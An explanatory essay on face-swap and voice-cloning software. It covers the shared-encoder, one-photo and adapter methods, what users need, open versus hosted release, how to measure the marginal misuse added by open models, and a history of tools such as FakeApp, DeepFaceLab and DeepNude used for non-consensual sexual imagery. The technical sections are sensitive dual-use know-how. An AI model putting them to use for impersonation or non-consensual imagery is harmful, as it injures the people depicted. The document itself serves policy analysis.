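# What the spread of face-swap software shows about misuse of open generative models

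## How face swaps and voice clones are made

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording, made or altered with machine learning, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The two kinds that matter most here are the face swap, which replaces one person's face with another's while keeping the original movement and expression, and the voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Film-makers, dubbing companies and people who have lost their speech use these techniques. So do fraudsters and people who make sexual images of others without consent.

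The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who published the first widely used face-swapping network. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018), an early paper on detecting such videos, dates the script to autumn 2017 and notes that it was first used for pornography. Free face-swap software has been public ever since, and free voice-cloning software followed. Developers deciding whether to publish a generative model therefore have nearly ten years of evidence on how much misuse publication adds. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what a user needed at each stage (how many pictures, what sort of computer, how many hours and how much skill), because those requirements have fallen a long way, through better methods as well as open release.

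### The 2017 method

The original face-swap method uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the picture from that list. In the version that Afchar and colleagues describe, the encoder reduces a face of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values each, from 12,288 numbers to 1,024. Training repeatedly compares the rebuilt face with the original and adjusts both networks to shrink the difference.

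Call the person in the video A, and the person whose face will replace theirs B. The trick is to train two autoencoders that share a single encoder, E, while each person gets a separate decoder, D_A or D_B. Training pushes them towards:

D_A(E(x_A)) ≈ x_A  and  D_B(E(x_B)) ≈ x_B

where x_A is any picture of A's face and x_B any picture of B's. To make the swap, the user then crosses the wires and computes D_B(E(x_A)). A's picture goes in, and B's decoder draws the result.

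The output has B's face with A's expression because the encoder must represent both people with only 1,024 numbers. It does best to use them for what varies between pictures, such as the angle of the head, the lighting and whether the mouth is open. Whatever stays constant about B, such as the shape of the nose, can be stored in B's decoder, which is trained only on B. This bottleneck separates the two kinds of information without any labels, but imperfectly, as Afchar and colleagues explain. A narrow bottleneck loses fine detail and blurs the face, while a wider one keeps the detail but lets A's features leak through, so the output starts to look like A again. Mirsky and Lee's survey, *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), also describes randomly warping the training faces, which helps the network fit one person's identity onto face shapes that were not in its training data.

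*DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which describes a popular open-source face-swap program, divides the work into extraction, training the autoencoder, and conversion. Extraction finds the face in every frame of both videos, lines it up with a standard template and masks out hands or hair. Conversion puts the generated face where the old one was, matches the skin colour, blends the edges and sharpens the result. An obstructed face can spoil extraction or conversion, which is why early fakes often showed a blurred patch or a doubled outline.

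This was demanding because users had to train the model themselves, and train it again for every new pair of people. A decoder that has learned B's face is no help with anyone else's. It can also draw B convincingly only from angles and in expressions like those in its training pictures, so Petrov and colleagues advise that larger image sets generally give better results (their software accepts up to about 100,000 images). Training uses a graphics card because it repeats the same arithmetic across all those images many thousands of times, and the card can do that arithmetic in parallel.

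Estimates of training time vary. Afchar and colleagues put it at several days on conventional processors, and *OGAN* (2020), a paper on disrupting deepfakes, gives several days even on high-end graphics cards. Petrov and colleagues limited their comparison to about three hours of training on one consumer card, and report that a machine with 2 GB of video memory can complete a project. Their three-hour runs used a lightweight model with faces of 96 by 96 pixels, which helps explain the difference. A user could therefore make a crude swap in a few hours, but a good one could take several days.

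### Swaps from a single photograph

Later methods no longer require the user to train a model, because the developer has already done so. Their key component is a face-recognition network, the kind used to check whether two photographs show the same person. The network turns a face into a list of numbers, called an identity embedding, that stays similar across pictures of one person and differs between people. Because the network has already been trained on many faces, it can produce a usable embedding from one photograph of a person who wasn't in its training data.

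Later face-swap systems followed the design of SimSwap (2020), according to *NullSwap* (2025). *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, a survey of the field by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes how SimSwap works. A generator network takes in the target picture, which supplies the pose, expression and background. Partway through, the system rescales the generator's internal features using values computed from the source person's embedding (numbers that represent their face), and the generator then completes the picture with that person's identity. FaceShifter, a similar system, adds the identity at several levels of detail instead of at one point. Each system uses the same trained weights (the numbers a network has learned) for any pair of faces.

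So a developer needs the thousands of images, the graphics card and the days of waiting only once. Li and colleagues note that injecting identity at a single point often transfers the inner face well but gets the outline of the head wrong. They also describe smaller versions for phones and one that runs on microcontrollers, which suggests that a basic swap now takes little computing power.

### Adapters for image models

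A face swap needs an existing picture or video to alter, but diffusion models, which most current image generators use, can make a new picture from a written description. During training, the developer adds noise to real images and the network learns to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and gradually turn it into an image that fits the user's text. A large diffusion model can draw people in general, but usually not a particular private individual, because it wasn't trained on pictures of that person.

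An adapter supplies the missing likeness. The common type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who devised it at Microsoft for language models. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices, and retraining one normally means changing every number in it. Hu and colleagues leave the original matrix W frozen and learn only a correction to it:

W' = W + BA

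If the matrix W has d rows and k columns, then the matrix B has d rows and r columns, and the matrix A has r rows and k columns, with r much smaller than d or k. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with r set to 4, full retraining changes a million numbers, whereas B and A together hold 8,000. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins and changes only as far as the new examples move it.

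The saving in memory makes training possible on a home computer with a strong graphics card. The saving in file size may matter more for misuse. In the largest case that Hu and colleagues tested, a full copy of the retrained model took 350 GB and the adapter 35 MB, and a user could swap one adapter for another in moments. Image adapters work the same way. One person trains an adapter on a few pictures of someone and uploads it to a model repository, a website for sharing models. Anyone who already has the base model can then download the small file and generate a potentially limitless number of images of that person, as Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) point out in *Deepfakes on Demand*. A video shared under the 2017 method did not give viewers the means to make more.

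### Cloning a voice

Voice cloning, like face swapping, once required heavy training and now requires only a brief sample. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, says the term "voice cloning" probably came from researchers who built synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease.

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2018) describes a Google system whose three separately trained parts illustrate the principle.

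- The speaker encoder turns a recording into a speaker embedding, the vocal counterpart of the identity embedding above. The team trained it on 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people, with the aim that two clips of one speaker should give similar embeddings and clips of different speakers should not. It needs no transcript.
- The speech generator (the authors call it a synthesizer) takes written text together with the embedding and predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment.
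- The vocoder converts the spectrogram into an audible waveform.

To copy a new voice, the user supplies about five seconds of speech and the words to say. Engineers call this zero-shot cloning, and it doesn't require retraining the model. The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the target's recordings. In their survey *Voice Cloning*, Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) reserve "few-shot" for fine-tuning on a few seconds to five minutes of audio.

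The 2018 voice clones were decent but not good enough to deceive. On a five-point scale of similarity, listeners gave 4.67 to two genuine recordings of the same person, 2.25 to recordings of two different people of the same sex, and 3.28 to a clone of a voice new to the system. The clone's score was closer to the score for two different people than to the score for the same person. According to the paper, the clone got the pitch and the broad character of the voice right but lost some of the person's manner of speaking.

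Current systems have closed much of that gap. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes downloadable models that were trained on more than five million hours of speech and can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. A language model predicts compact audio codes instead of a spectrogram, and a decoder turns the codes into sound. The smaller version starts producing audio in about a tenth of a second and generates speech roughly three times faster than it plays back. King thinks synthetic speech is now natural enough that it may deceive listeners, and he regards this as a step change after decades of gradual improvement.

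Voice conversion starts from a person's speech rather than from text, as text-to-speech does. *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges* (Sisman, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2020) defines it as changing the speaker's identity while keeping the words. An encoder extracts what the source speaker said, and a decoder generates it again using the target speaker's embedding. Voice conversion is more like face swapping than text-to-speech is, because a human performance drives the result. Some systems work as the person speaks, which makes live impersonation possible. The output can carry traces of the source speaker, and King expects every such system to work better with some pairs of voices than with others.

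### What the user has to bring

The table sets the methods side by side. The entries on skill are inferences from the steps that each method leaves to the user.

| Method | Images or audio | Hardware | Time | Skill | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-encoder face swap | Two videos, or hundreds to about 100,000 face images | Graphics card; 2 GB of video memory at the low end | About 3 hours for a crude result, several days for a good one | Running a program in several stages and judging when to stop | Afchar and colleagues; Petrov and colleagues |
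| One-image face swap | One photograph, plus the picture or video to alter | A phone is enough for the lightest versions | No training | Very little in an app; some coding without one | Li and colleagues |
| Making an adapter | About 20 images | 24 GB of video memory | About 15 minutes | Choosing images and running a training program | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Using a shared adapter | A written prompt | A computer that can run the base model | No training | Loading a file | Hawkins and colleagues |
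| Voice clone by fine-tuning | A few seconds to 5 minutes of speech | A computer that can train the model | Hundreds of training steps | Running a training program | Azzuni and El Saddik; Jia and colleagues |
| Zero-shot voice clone | 3 to 5 seconds of speech, plus text | One graphics processor | Speech starts almost at once | Very little with an interface | *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*; Jia and colleagues |
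| Voice conversion | A sample of the target, plus the user's own speech | Varies by system | Live in some systems | Speaking as the target would | King |

The lowest figures in the table apply only when someone else has already trained a model and made it available to the user. There are two ways to make a model available, and they differ in who keeps control of it.

### Open release and hosted service

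An open release publishes a tool's code or a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change it without the maker's control. Users who get only the code have to train the model themselves, and weights are close to useless without code to run them. The licence sets out what users may legally do. Developers can publish some parts and withhold others. *Antalia-2 Mini* (2026), for instance, released the weights of a small Turkish speech model and the code to run it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but withheld the training code and training data.

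A hosted service runs on its operator's computers. The user sends a photograph or a sentence and gets back the result, so the operator can filter, log or refuse requests, and can close an account or the whole service. King notes that practically all large companies in the field will build a custom voice from a customer's recordings, and that the customer needs little or no skill. The same model can be offered both as a hosted service and as a download. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), for example, announces downloadable weights for a large voice-cloning model alongside the company's own website. The website's rules then apply only to people who use the website.

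Once someone has downloaded the files, the maker cannot get them back. The copy works without contacting the maker, and its owner can duplicate it or post it elsewhere. Deleting the original page stops further downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies. The licence gives the maker grounds for a lawsuit but no technical means of stopping anyone, and the copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is expressly irrevocable. A user who controls the program can also run it without its safety filters. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) gives the example of FaceSwap, an open-source project with a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content but no real technical barrier to making it.

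Hosted services aren't necessarily safe, though. Their operators can refuse requests, but some set up the service intending not to. Nudify apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual deepfake, are often hosted services. Keeping a model private also protects people only to the extent that nothing similar is already public. Meta withheld its Voicebox speech model because of the risk of misuse, but King remarks that a bad actor could already build a system from plenty of other open-source codebases.

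### From research code to a paid service

Few ordinary users have ever used a research repository directly. Several layers separate them from the repositories, and each layer removes a requirement that users would otherwise have to meet.

1. Research code shows how the method works. Its user must be able to program, gather data and train the networks.
2. Trained weights remove the training. This layer counted for little with the 2017 method, where each pair of faces needed its own decoder, and for a great deal with one-image swaps and voice clones.
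3. A packaged interface removes the programming. FakeApp did this for the original script. Petrov and colleagues, who wanted their program to work like a "point-and-shoot camera", hid the difficult choices behind default settings.
4. A written guide or video tutorial tells the newcomer which tool to pick and what to do when it fails. That sounds trivial, but when Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, ran a pilot study, finding the right tool was the participants' biggest difficulty and debugging it came next.
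5. A paid service removes everything except the photograph and the payment.

Ding and Suresh trace this chain for sexual deepfakes of adults, from open face-swap models through user-facing "nudifying" software to people who make deepfakes for a fee. They also include the code hosts, discussion forums, search engines and payment firms that support it from outside. The layers depend on one another much less once they have been built. A service with its own copy of the code and weights can keep selling images after the public repository is gone, and its customers may never have known the repository existed.

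## How to measure what an open release adds to misuse

A tool's marginal uplift is the additional misuse caused by its release. Nobody can observe the baseline, which is what would have happened without the release, so every estimate of uplift depends on a judgement about what people would have used instead.

### A simple model

Divide the population into groups by skill, and call any one of them g. The group has N_g people. A share w_g of them is willing to misuse the tool, for example to make a sexual deepfake, and a share p_g of the willing is able to. The number of misusers is then

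M = Σ N_g × w_g × p_g

and, if the release changes only what people are able to do, the uplift is

U = Σ N_g × w_g × Δp_g

where Δp_g is the share able with the release minus the share able under the baseline.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 willing experts and 100,000 willing novices. If a release raises the share who can make a convincing fake from 80% to 90% among experts and from 1% to 20% among novices, it adds 100 expert misusers and 19,000 novice ones. Experts go from 44% of 1,800 misusers to about 4% of 20,900. So a release that hardly helps experts can still change who the typical misuser is, and an evaluation that tests only experts will miss almost all of the increase in misusers.

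The size of the group matters as much as the change in ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In the example, novice ability rises twentyfold, but with only 50 willing novices, that would add about ten people able to do it.

Availability may also change willingness. Someone who would never spend days training a network might upload a photograph out of curiosity, and someone whose friends do it may come to think of it as normal. (New laws and bad publicity could push the other way.) If the willing share changes by Δw_g, a group's uplift becomes

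N_g × (w_g × Δp_g + p'_g × Δw_g)

where p'_g is the share able after the release. Say the 100,000 willing novices are 10% of a million people, and the release raises that to 12%. Of the 20,000 newly willing people, 20% are able, which adds 4,000 misusers to the 19,000. An experiment that assigns its participants a task can't measure this second term, because the researcher has supplied the willingness.

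The formula also counts people, and one person may make a single image or ten thousand. An estimate of harm would need the output per person and the damage each item does. The formula also wrongly treats the groups as independent. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide the potential users of an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and argue that the interaction between these tiers matters more than any one of them. A capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then simply download. In the example, a handful of experts may be the reason that 20% of the novices are able.

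### Choosing the baseline

The baseline enters the calculation through Δp_g. Suppose that 20% of willing novices can make a convincing fake after a new open face-swap program is released, and that the invented figure of 100,000 still applies.

- If the alternative is an image editor such as Photoshop, which perhaps 1% of them could use well enough, the program adds 19,000 misusers.
- If the alternative is a hosted service that 12% would manage to use despite its price and filters, the program adds 8,000.
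- If another open program already serves 19% of them, the new one adds 1,000.

These alternatives all exist. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people used Photoshop to make sexual images of others long before 2017. They also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, since users get round its safeguards too. An analyst who takes a hosted service as the baseline therefore has to estimate how often its filters fail. Open face-swap programs had already been public for five years when open image generators arrived in 2022.

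Another problem with hosted services is that they may run on the open release, as in the chain that Ding and Suresh traced. If an app depends on a copy of the open weights, an analyst who counts it as part of the baseline will underestimate how much the release added to misuse.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer choosing whether to publish today needs to know what people would use otherwise, including every open tool already in circulation. Someone judging open release as a whole since 2017 has to compare against a world without any of those tools. The first comparison can show almost no added misuse and the second a very large amount, and both can be correct.

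### Six steps for judging the evidence

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether existing research had established marginal risk for open foundation models, meaning large models that developers adapt to many purposes and whose weights are widely available. They borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and set out six things that a complete analysis should do:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
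2. Establish how much of this misuse already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical (spam filters) or legal.
4. Give evidence of what open models add, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Assess how easily society could defend against the addition, allowing for new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The first, second and fourth steps supply the formula's groups, baseline ability and change in ability. The steps on defence concern how much misuse turns into harm, since ten thousand phishing emails do little damage if a spam filter catches them all.

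Kapoor and colleagues then picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which steps it completed. They used Thiel and colleagues (2023) for child abuse material, Lakatos (2023) for sexual deepfakes, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) for voice-clone scams, Gopal and colleagues (2023) for biological weapons, and Seger and colleagues (2023) for cyberattacks. The other two studies, on spear-phishing and disinformation, were also incomplete.

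| Step | Child abuse material (Thiel) | Sexual deepfakes (Lakatos) | Voice-clone scams (Ovadya and Whittlestone) | Biological weapons (Gopal) | Cyberattacks (Seger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Existing risk | Full | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Existing defences | Full | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Full | Partial | Partial | None | None |
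| Ease of defence | Full | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Full | None | Full | None | None |

Each column of this table rates the completeness of one study, and the table does not rank dangers. A gap means that the study skipped a step, and the risk could still be large.

The fourth row matters most here. Thiel and colleagues had a measured baseline and evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from the openly available Stable Diffusion models. Photorealistic computer-generated material made up less than 1% of the child abuse material on the forums they examined. Lakatos linked the growth of nudify services to open models but didn't compare them with closed models or with Photoshop. On voice clones, Ovadya and Whittlestone discussed how openness makes a system easier to reproduce and modify, but made little direct comparison with the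 alternatives. They were writing in 2019, not long after the Google system whose clones listeners could readily tell from the real speaker. Gopal and colleagues did not compare what an open model reveals about pathogens with what anyone can find on the internet, and Seger and colleagues offered no evidence that open models had contributed to an actual cyberattack.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models for sexual deepfakes to be considerable, because users can make and share versions of an open model tuned to particular people, whereas the developer of a closed model can enforce some limits. They thought defence would be hard because the models run on a phone or a laptop and copies are widespread, but they considered it feasible to crack down on the distribution of models tailored for this purpose.

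Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. Even the hosted baseline offered limited protection, since a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the code's owner.

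That second judgement is now out of date. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two closed models in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had measured, and describes the open release of highly cyber-capable models as a persistent and irreversible risk. The judgement on sexual deepfakes has held up better because it was based on recorded misuse by people with ordinary computers. Hostility to openness is unlikely to explain that judgement, since the group that made it included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all publish or host open models.

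### The NTIA report and what came after

In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI asked the US Commerce Department for a report on models with widely available weights. The job went to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

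- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models that are already open.

The last condition exists because a restriction on release can do little about files that people have already downloaded. But it makes the test very hard to apply. Researchers mostly study models after release, so, as NTIA acknowledged, the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only once it is too late. The history of face-swap software is valuable here because the release is nine years old and its effects have had time to show.

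NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether restrictions on open weights were warranted, or to rule out future restrictions. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor emerging risks but not restrict the models then available.

NTIA was much firmer about sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. It found that open models had increased the risk compared with closed models and older technology, because they let people produce more material faster. Comparably realistic fakes had previously taken a lot of time and considerable skill with photo-editing software. NTIA doubted that open models made much difference yet to political deepfakes, since closed models could already produce them. For instance, the fake recording of President Biden that reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024 came from a proprietary voice-cloning model.

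The formal scope of NTIA's report excluded the models behind the clearest harm it described. The executive order covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA set the threshold at 10 billion. It knew of no open text-to-image model that large. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it named as a source of abusive images, has 860 million parameters.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the White House's AI Action Plan that July encouraged the development of open-weight models. NTIA's report is now of historical interest, but its method is still used elsewhere. In a framework published in 2026 by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues also tell developers to compare a release with existing tools and proprietary models. They consider the added risk minimal if the model offers only what is already cheap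 and easy to get.

Tse and colleagues specify what to compare in more detail than NTIA does. They say a developer should measure what a well-resourced user could extract from the weights after removing the safeguards, since someone will try, and should set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly suggests setting the threshold well below human expert level, perhaps halfway. Depending on the result, the developer releases the model in full (green), restricts or stages the release (yellow), or keeps the model private pending re-evaluation (red). Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more broadly and through an online interface, and only later as downloadable weights.

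This is sensible for the models it addresses, but it would have done little about face swaps. The framework applies to models near the frontier of capability, and its red lines concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, mass manipulation and loss of control. It recommends lighter measures for releases well below the frontier, which include face-swap programs and image adapters. These cause harm because they are small, cheap and good enough. A model raises p_g for nearly everyone if it runs on a phone, but only for a few well-equipped groups if it needs a company's data centre.

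### Small steps that add up

Suppose ten developers publish face-swap tools one after another, each a little easier to use than the last, and each tool raises the share of novices able to use one by two percentage points. If 100,000 novices are willing to misuse such tools, every developer can correctly say that its own release added only 2,000 misusers, although the ten releases together added 20,000. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of AI risks, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning for open weights in particular.

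The trouble gets worse when tools overlap. A LessWrong post with the title *marginal risk is bs* makes the simple assumption that, with three to ten developers, each one's marginal risk should be the total divided by three to ten. A commenter disputed this, and arithmetic supports the objection. Take three free programs, and let each give a willing novice an independent 80% chance of success. With all three available, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of them it is still 96%. Each developer's marginal contribution is about three percentage points, so the three contributions sum to less than a tenth of the effect they have jointly. (The same arithmetic suggests that taking down one program while two others remain will achieve very little.)

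AI companies have made the problem harder to spot by using different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they variously compare a model with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) sort baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so the uplift those models provide counts as part of the background. They found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which they meant.

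GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes policies that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". That may be true of each company in turn, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

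The case for measuring marginal risk is good, up to a point. If a tool is freely available elsewhere, withholding another copy gives up the benefits and prevents almost no harm. Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk, as GovAI notes, and using it keeps regulators from holding open models to stricter rules than equally risky closed ones. NTIA used it for that purpose, but said that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The *International AI Safety Report* proposes first setting a limit on total risk, then comparing each marginal increase with it. Britain's nuclear industry has such a limit, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Tse and colleagues add that developers should periodically check whether the accumulated trend has changed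 the point at which a release is safe.

This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to choose the limit, and Tse and colleagues observe that no one has yet set thresholds specific to open-weight models. It is hard to say what the limit should be for sexual deepfakes, where no rate is obviously tolerable. The workable option for now is to report uplift against both a baseline that changes with the available tools and a fixed one. For face-swap software, the fixed baseline would be the situation in summer 2017, just before the first script came out.

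### What each kind of evidence can show

No single source supplies all the terms in the formula, and some sources are much better than others for separating cause from coincidence. The kinds of evidence on synthetic media are ranked roughly below, starting with the best for establishing cause.

1. **Controlled experiments**, often called uplift studies, give a tool or a guide to some participants and withhold it from others. If chance decides who gets it, the difference in success is an effect of the help. This is the best evidence on Δp_g, but it covers a small group, in artificial conditions, with borrowed motives. A study that gives everyone the same tools and counts the successes has no baseline, so it measures p_g and leaves the change unknown.
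2. **Sudden events with a comparison** come next. A host closes a forum on a known date, say, and researchers follow activity there and in similar places that the closure didn't touch. This captures real behaviour, willingness included. The main risk is displacement to somewhere the researchers aren't counting, which looks just like decline.
3. **Comparisons of open and closed systems** show which kind of tool misusers choose. They can't show what the same people would have done without it, and the systems usually differ in price, quality and fame as well as openness.
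4. **Repeated counts, surveys and crime records** are the best guide to scale. They are weak on cause because so much changed at once. Methods improved, apps got cheaper and the news coverage grew, all while open releases continued. Police figures also rise when more victims come forward.
5. **Forum studies** reveal how newcomers learn, which is essential for understanding why a release helped. But they observe people who post, and those who tried once and gave up in silence are missing.
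6. **Case histories** establish what happened and in what order. That can rule a cause out, since a tool cannot explain misuse that preceded it. It can rarely establish one.

The lower entries still matter for estimating the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies to estimate the risk without language models, and has domain experts check the result before estimating what the models add. Separating the two estimates also suits face swaps. An experiment might find that an easy program raises novices' success rate by 19 percentage points, but that could mean ten new misusers or 19,000, depending on how many people are willing to try. Only surveys and records from outside the laboratory can show how many are willing.

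## Case histories of face-swap tools, 2017 to 2026

### Fakes before 2017

In the 1990s people traded fake nude pictures of celebrities on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. By 1999 there were so many that the actress Alyssa Milano's mother started a website to help celebrities take back their images. People made the pictures by hand in image editors, which took a lot of time and, as NTIA noted, considerable skill to make the result look real, but sharing them required neither. South Korean police arrested 97 people in 2010 for spreading fake nudes of one pop group, Girls' Generation.

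People outside entertainment were targets too. Diane Rwigara, who tried to run for president of Rwanda in 2017, said that Photoshopped nudes of her were part of an effort to silence her. Some revenge porn sites were doing by hand what the new software would automate, according to Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018).

Fake video used to be much harder to make than fake stills. Hany Farid, an image-forensics expert then at Dartmouth College, says in Rolling Stone's *Face-Swapping Porn* that a convincing fake used to need the resources of "a government agency or big-budget Hollywood production company". So if the baseline is summer 2017, face-swap software accounts for nearly all the fake sexual video that amateurs have made since, but only some of the fake stills.

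### The first script and FakeApp

Timothy Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, dates the Reddit forum r/deepfakes to 2 November 2017. Its founder, a user called "deepfakes", wanted to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos, and he shared his method with the forum. Programmers who later built on his work described the academic face-swapping code of the time as fragmentary and confusing. He gathered it into one working collection.

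That spared users the research, but they still had to install and run code, collect hundreds of pictures, own a graphics card and wait. The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* (2018) describes the first users as a "rather small community", though Anderson reports several thousand visitors early on, many of whom made and posted their own videos.

FakeApp followed in January 2018. It was a free Windows program by a different Reddit user, "deepfakeapp", who told The Register that the two were separate people, though they appear to have collaborated to some degree. In the interview, which Zeus News' *FYI* reproduces, the developer said the aim was to spread the technology to people "who don't necessarily have a tech background". FakeApp guided users through every step from preparing the pictures to producing the video. They did not need to install Python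 (the programming language of the original script) or read code.

A user still needed an Nvidia graphics card, hundreds or thousands of pictures of the target and several hours for training. The Register's reporter supposed that only a determined pervert would go to the trouble.

The forum had more than 17,000 followers when The Register wrote about FakeApp, and almost 30,000 when IBTimes UK covered it. Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of 'Deepfake' celebrity porn videos* gives a reported total of over 100,000 downloads since January. None of these figures measures how many people made face-swaps, since followers may only watch and some downloads go unused.

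The first videos showed famous women, of whom there was plenty of footage. Vice recounts that Reddit users then began to share fakes of private citizens, including former high-school girlfriends. Stylist, citing Vice's technology section Motherboard, says people were using FakeApp on acquaintances, friends, classmates and ex-partners. A year later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) reported that makers were taking photographs of "everyday women" from the web.

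FakeApp had at least one well-known benign use. In April 2018 BuzzFeed used it to put the actor Jordan Peele's mouth onto old footage of President Obama, to demonstrate what such software could do (Resnick, *Deepfakes and Fake Media are Coming for our Memories*, 2018). Reddit had closed r/deepfakes by then, as DW reported that February (*Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*, 2018), but the code had already spread elsewhere.

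### Faceswap and DeepFaceLab

Volunteers had taken up the script as an open-source project called Faceswap. A copy of its project page, *deepfakes_faceswap*, calls it a "non official project" based on the original Reddit thread and says that the Reddit user does not run it. The manifesto on the page begins, "Faceswap is not porn." The developers present the program as a way to learn about machine learning and say that many of them never make a video and just tinker with the code.

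Faceswap gradually became easier to install. Packt's *Looking at existing deepfake software*, a book chapter by some of its developers, describes installers for Windows and Linux that fetch everything the program needs. Faceswap runs on graphics cards from several makers, or slowly on an ordinary processor. A mirror of the code, *faceswap*, shows about 55,100 stars on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest among people with GitHub accounts and miss everyone who downloads the program without one. In Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, the developers write that they are "very troubled" that people have used Faceswap unethically.

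DeepFaceLab began as a fork (a separately developed copy) of Faceswap. Its main developer, known as Ivan Perov or "iperov", published it in 2018. Petrov and colleagues say the project was meant to make the public aware of face manipulation and to supply forgery-detection researchers with high-quality fakes. The project hid the difficult settings, and one of its developers ran an offshoot on Google's cloud computers, which spared some users the cost of a graphics card.

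DeepFaceLab still needed thousands of pictures of one person for the best results, so it suited committed hobbyists working on film stars much better than a teenager with six photographs of a classmate. Nothing in its record resembles the sudden increase in the number of people making face swaps that came with FakeApp. It improved what enthusiasts could make, and almost all of them adopted it. Vice reporters found in a 2022 investigation, *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’ to Vile*, that most makers of sexual deepfakes credited DeepFaceLab. One member of its chat server had posted more than 400 such videos.

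### DeepNude and the closed apps

In June 2019 a small group of programmers released DeepNude, a nudify app for Windows and Linux that did not swap faces. The magazine Dazed reported that it cost $50, worked with a single click and did not work on men. The app's maker had found more nude pictures of women than of men to train it on, but the programmers said a male version was on the way. There was also a free version.

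DeepNude users needed only one photograph to make a fake nude, with no training, code or patience required. Katelyn Bowden, who founded the campaign group Badass, pointed out that a woman could now become a victim of revenge porn without having taken a nude picture. The programmers said watermarks would mark each image as fake. Demand after the first press reports overloaded their server, and they withdrew the program within days, but copies continued to circulate.

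Programmers sold DeepNude as a finished product for one abusive purpose, and open-source versions appeared afterwards. Its history is therefore poor evidence that abuse follows the publishing of code.

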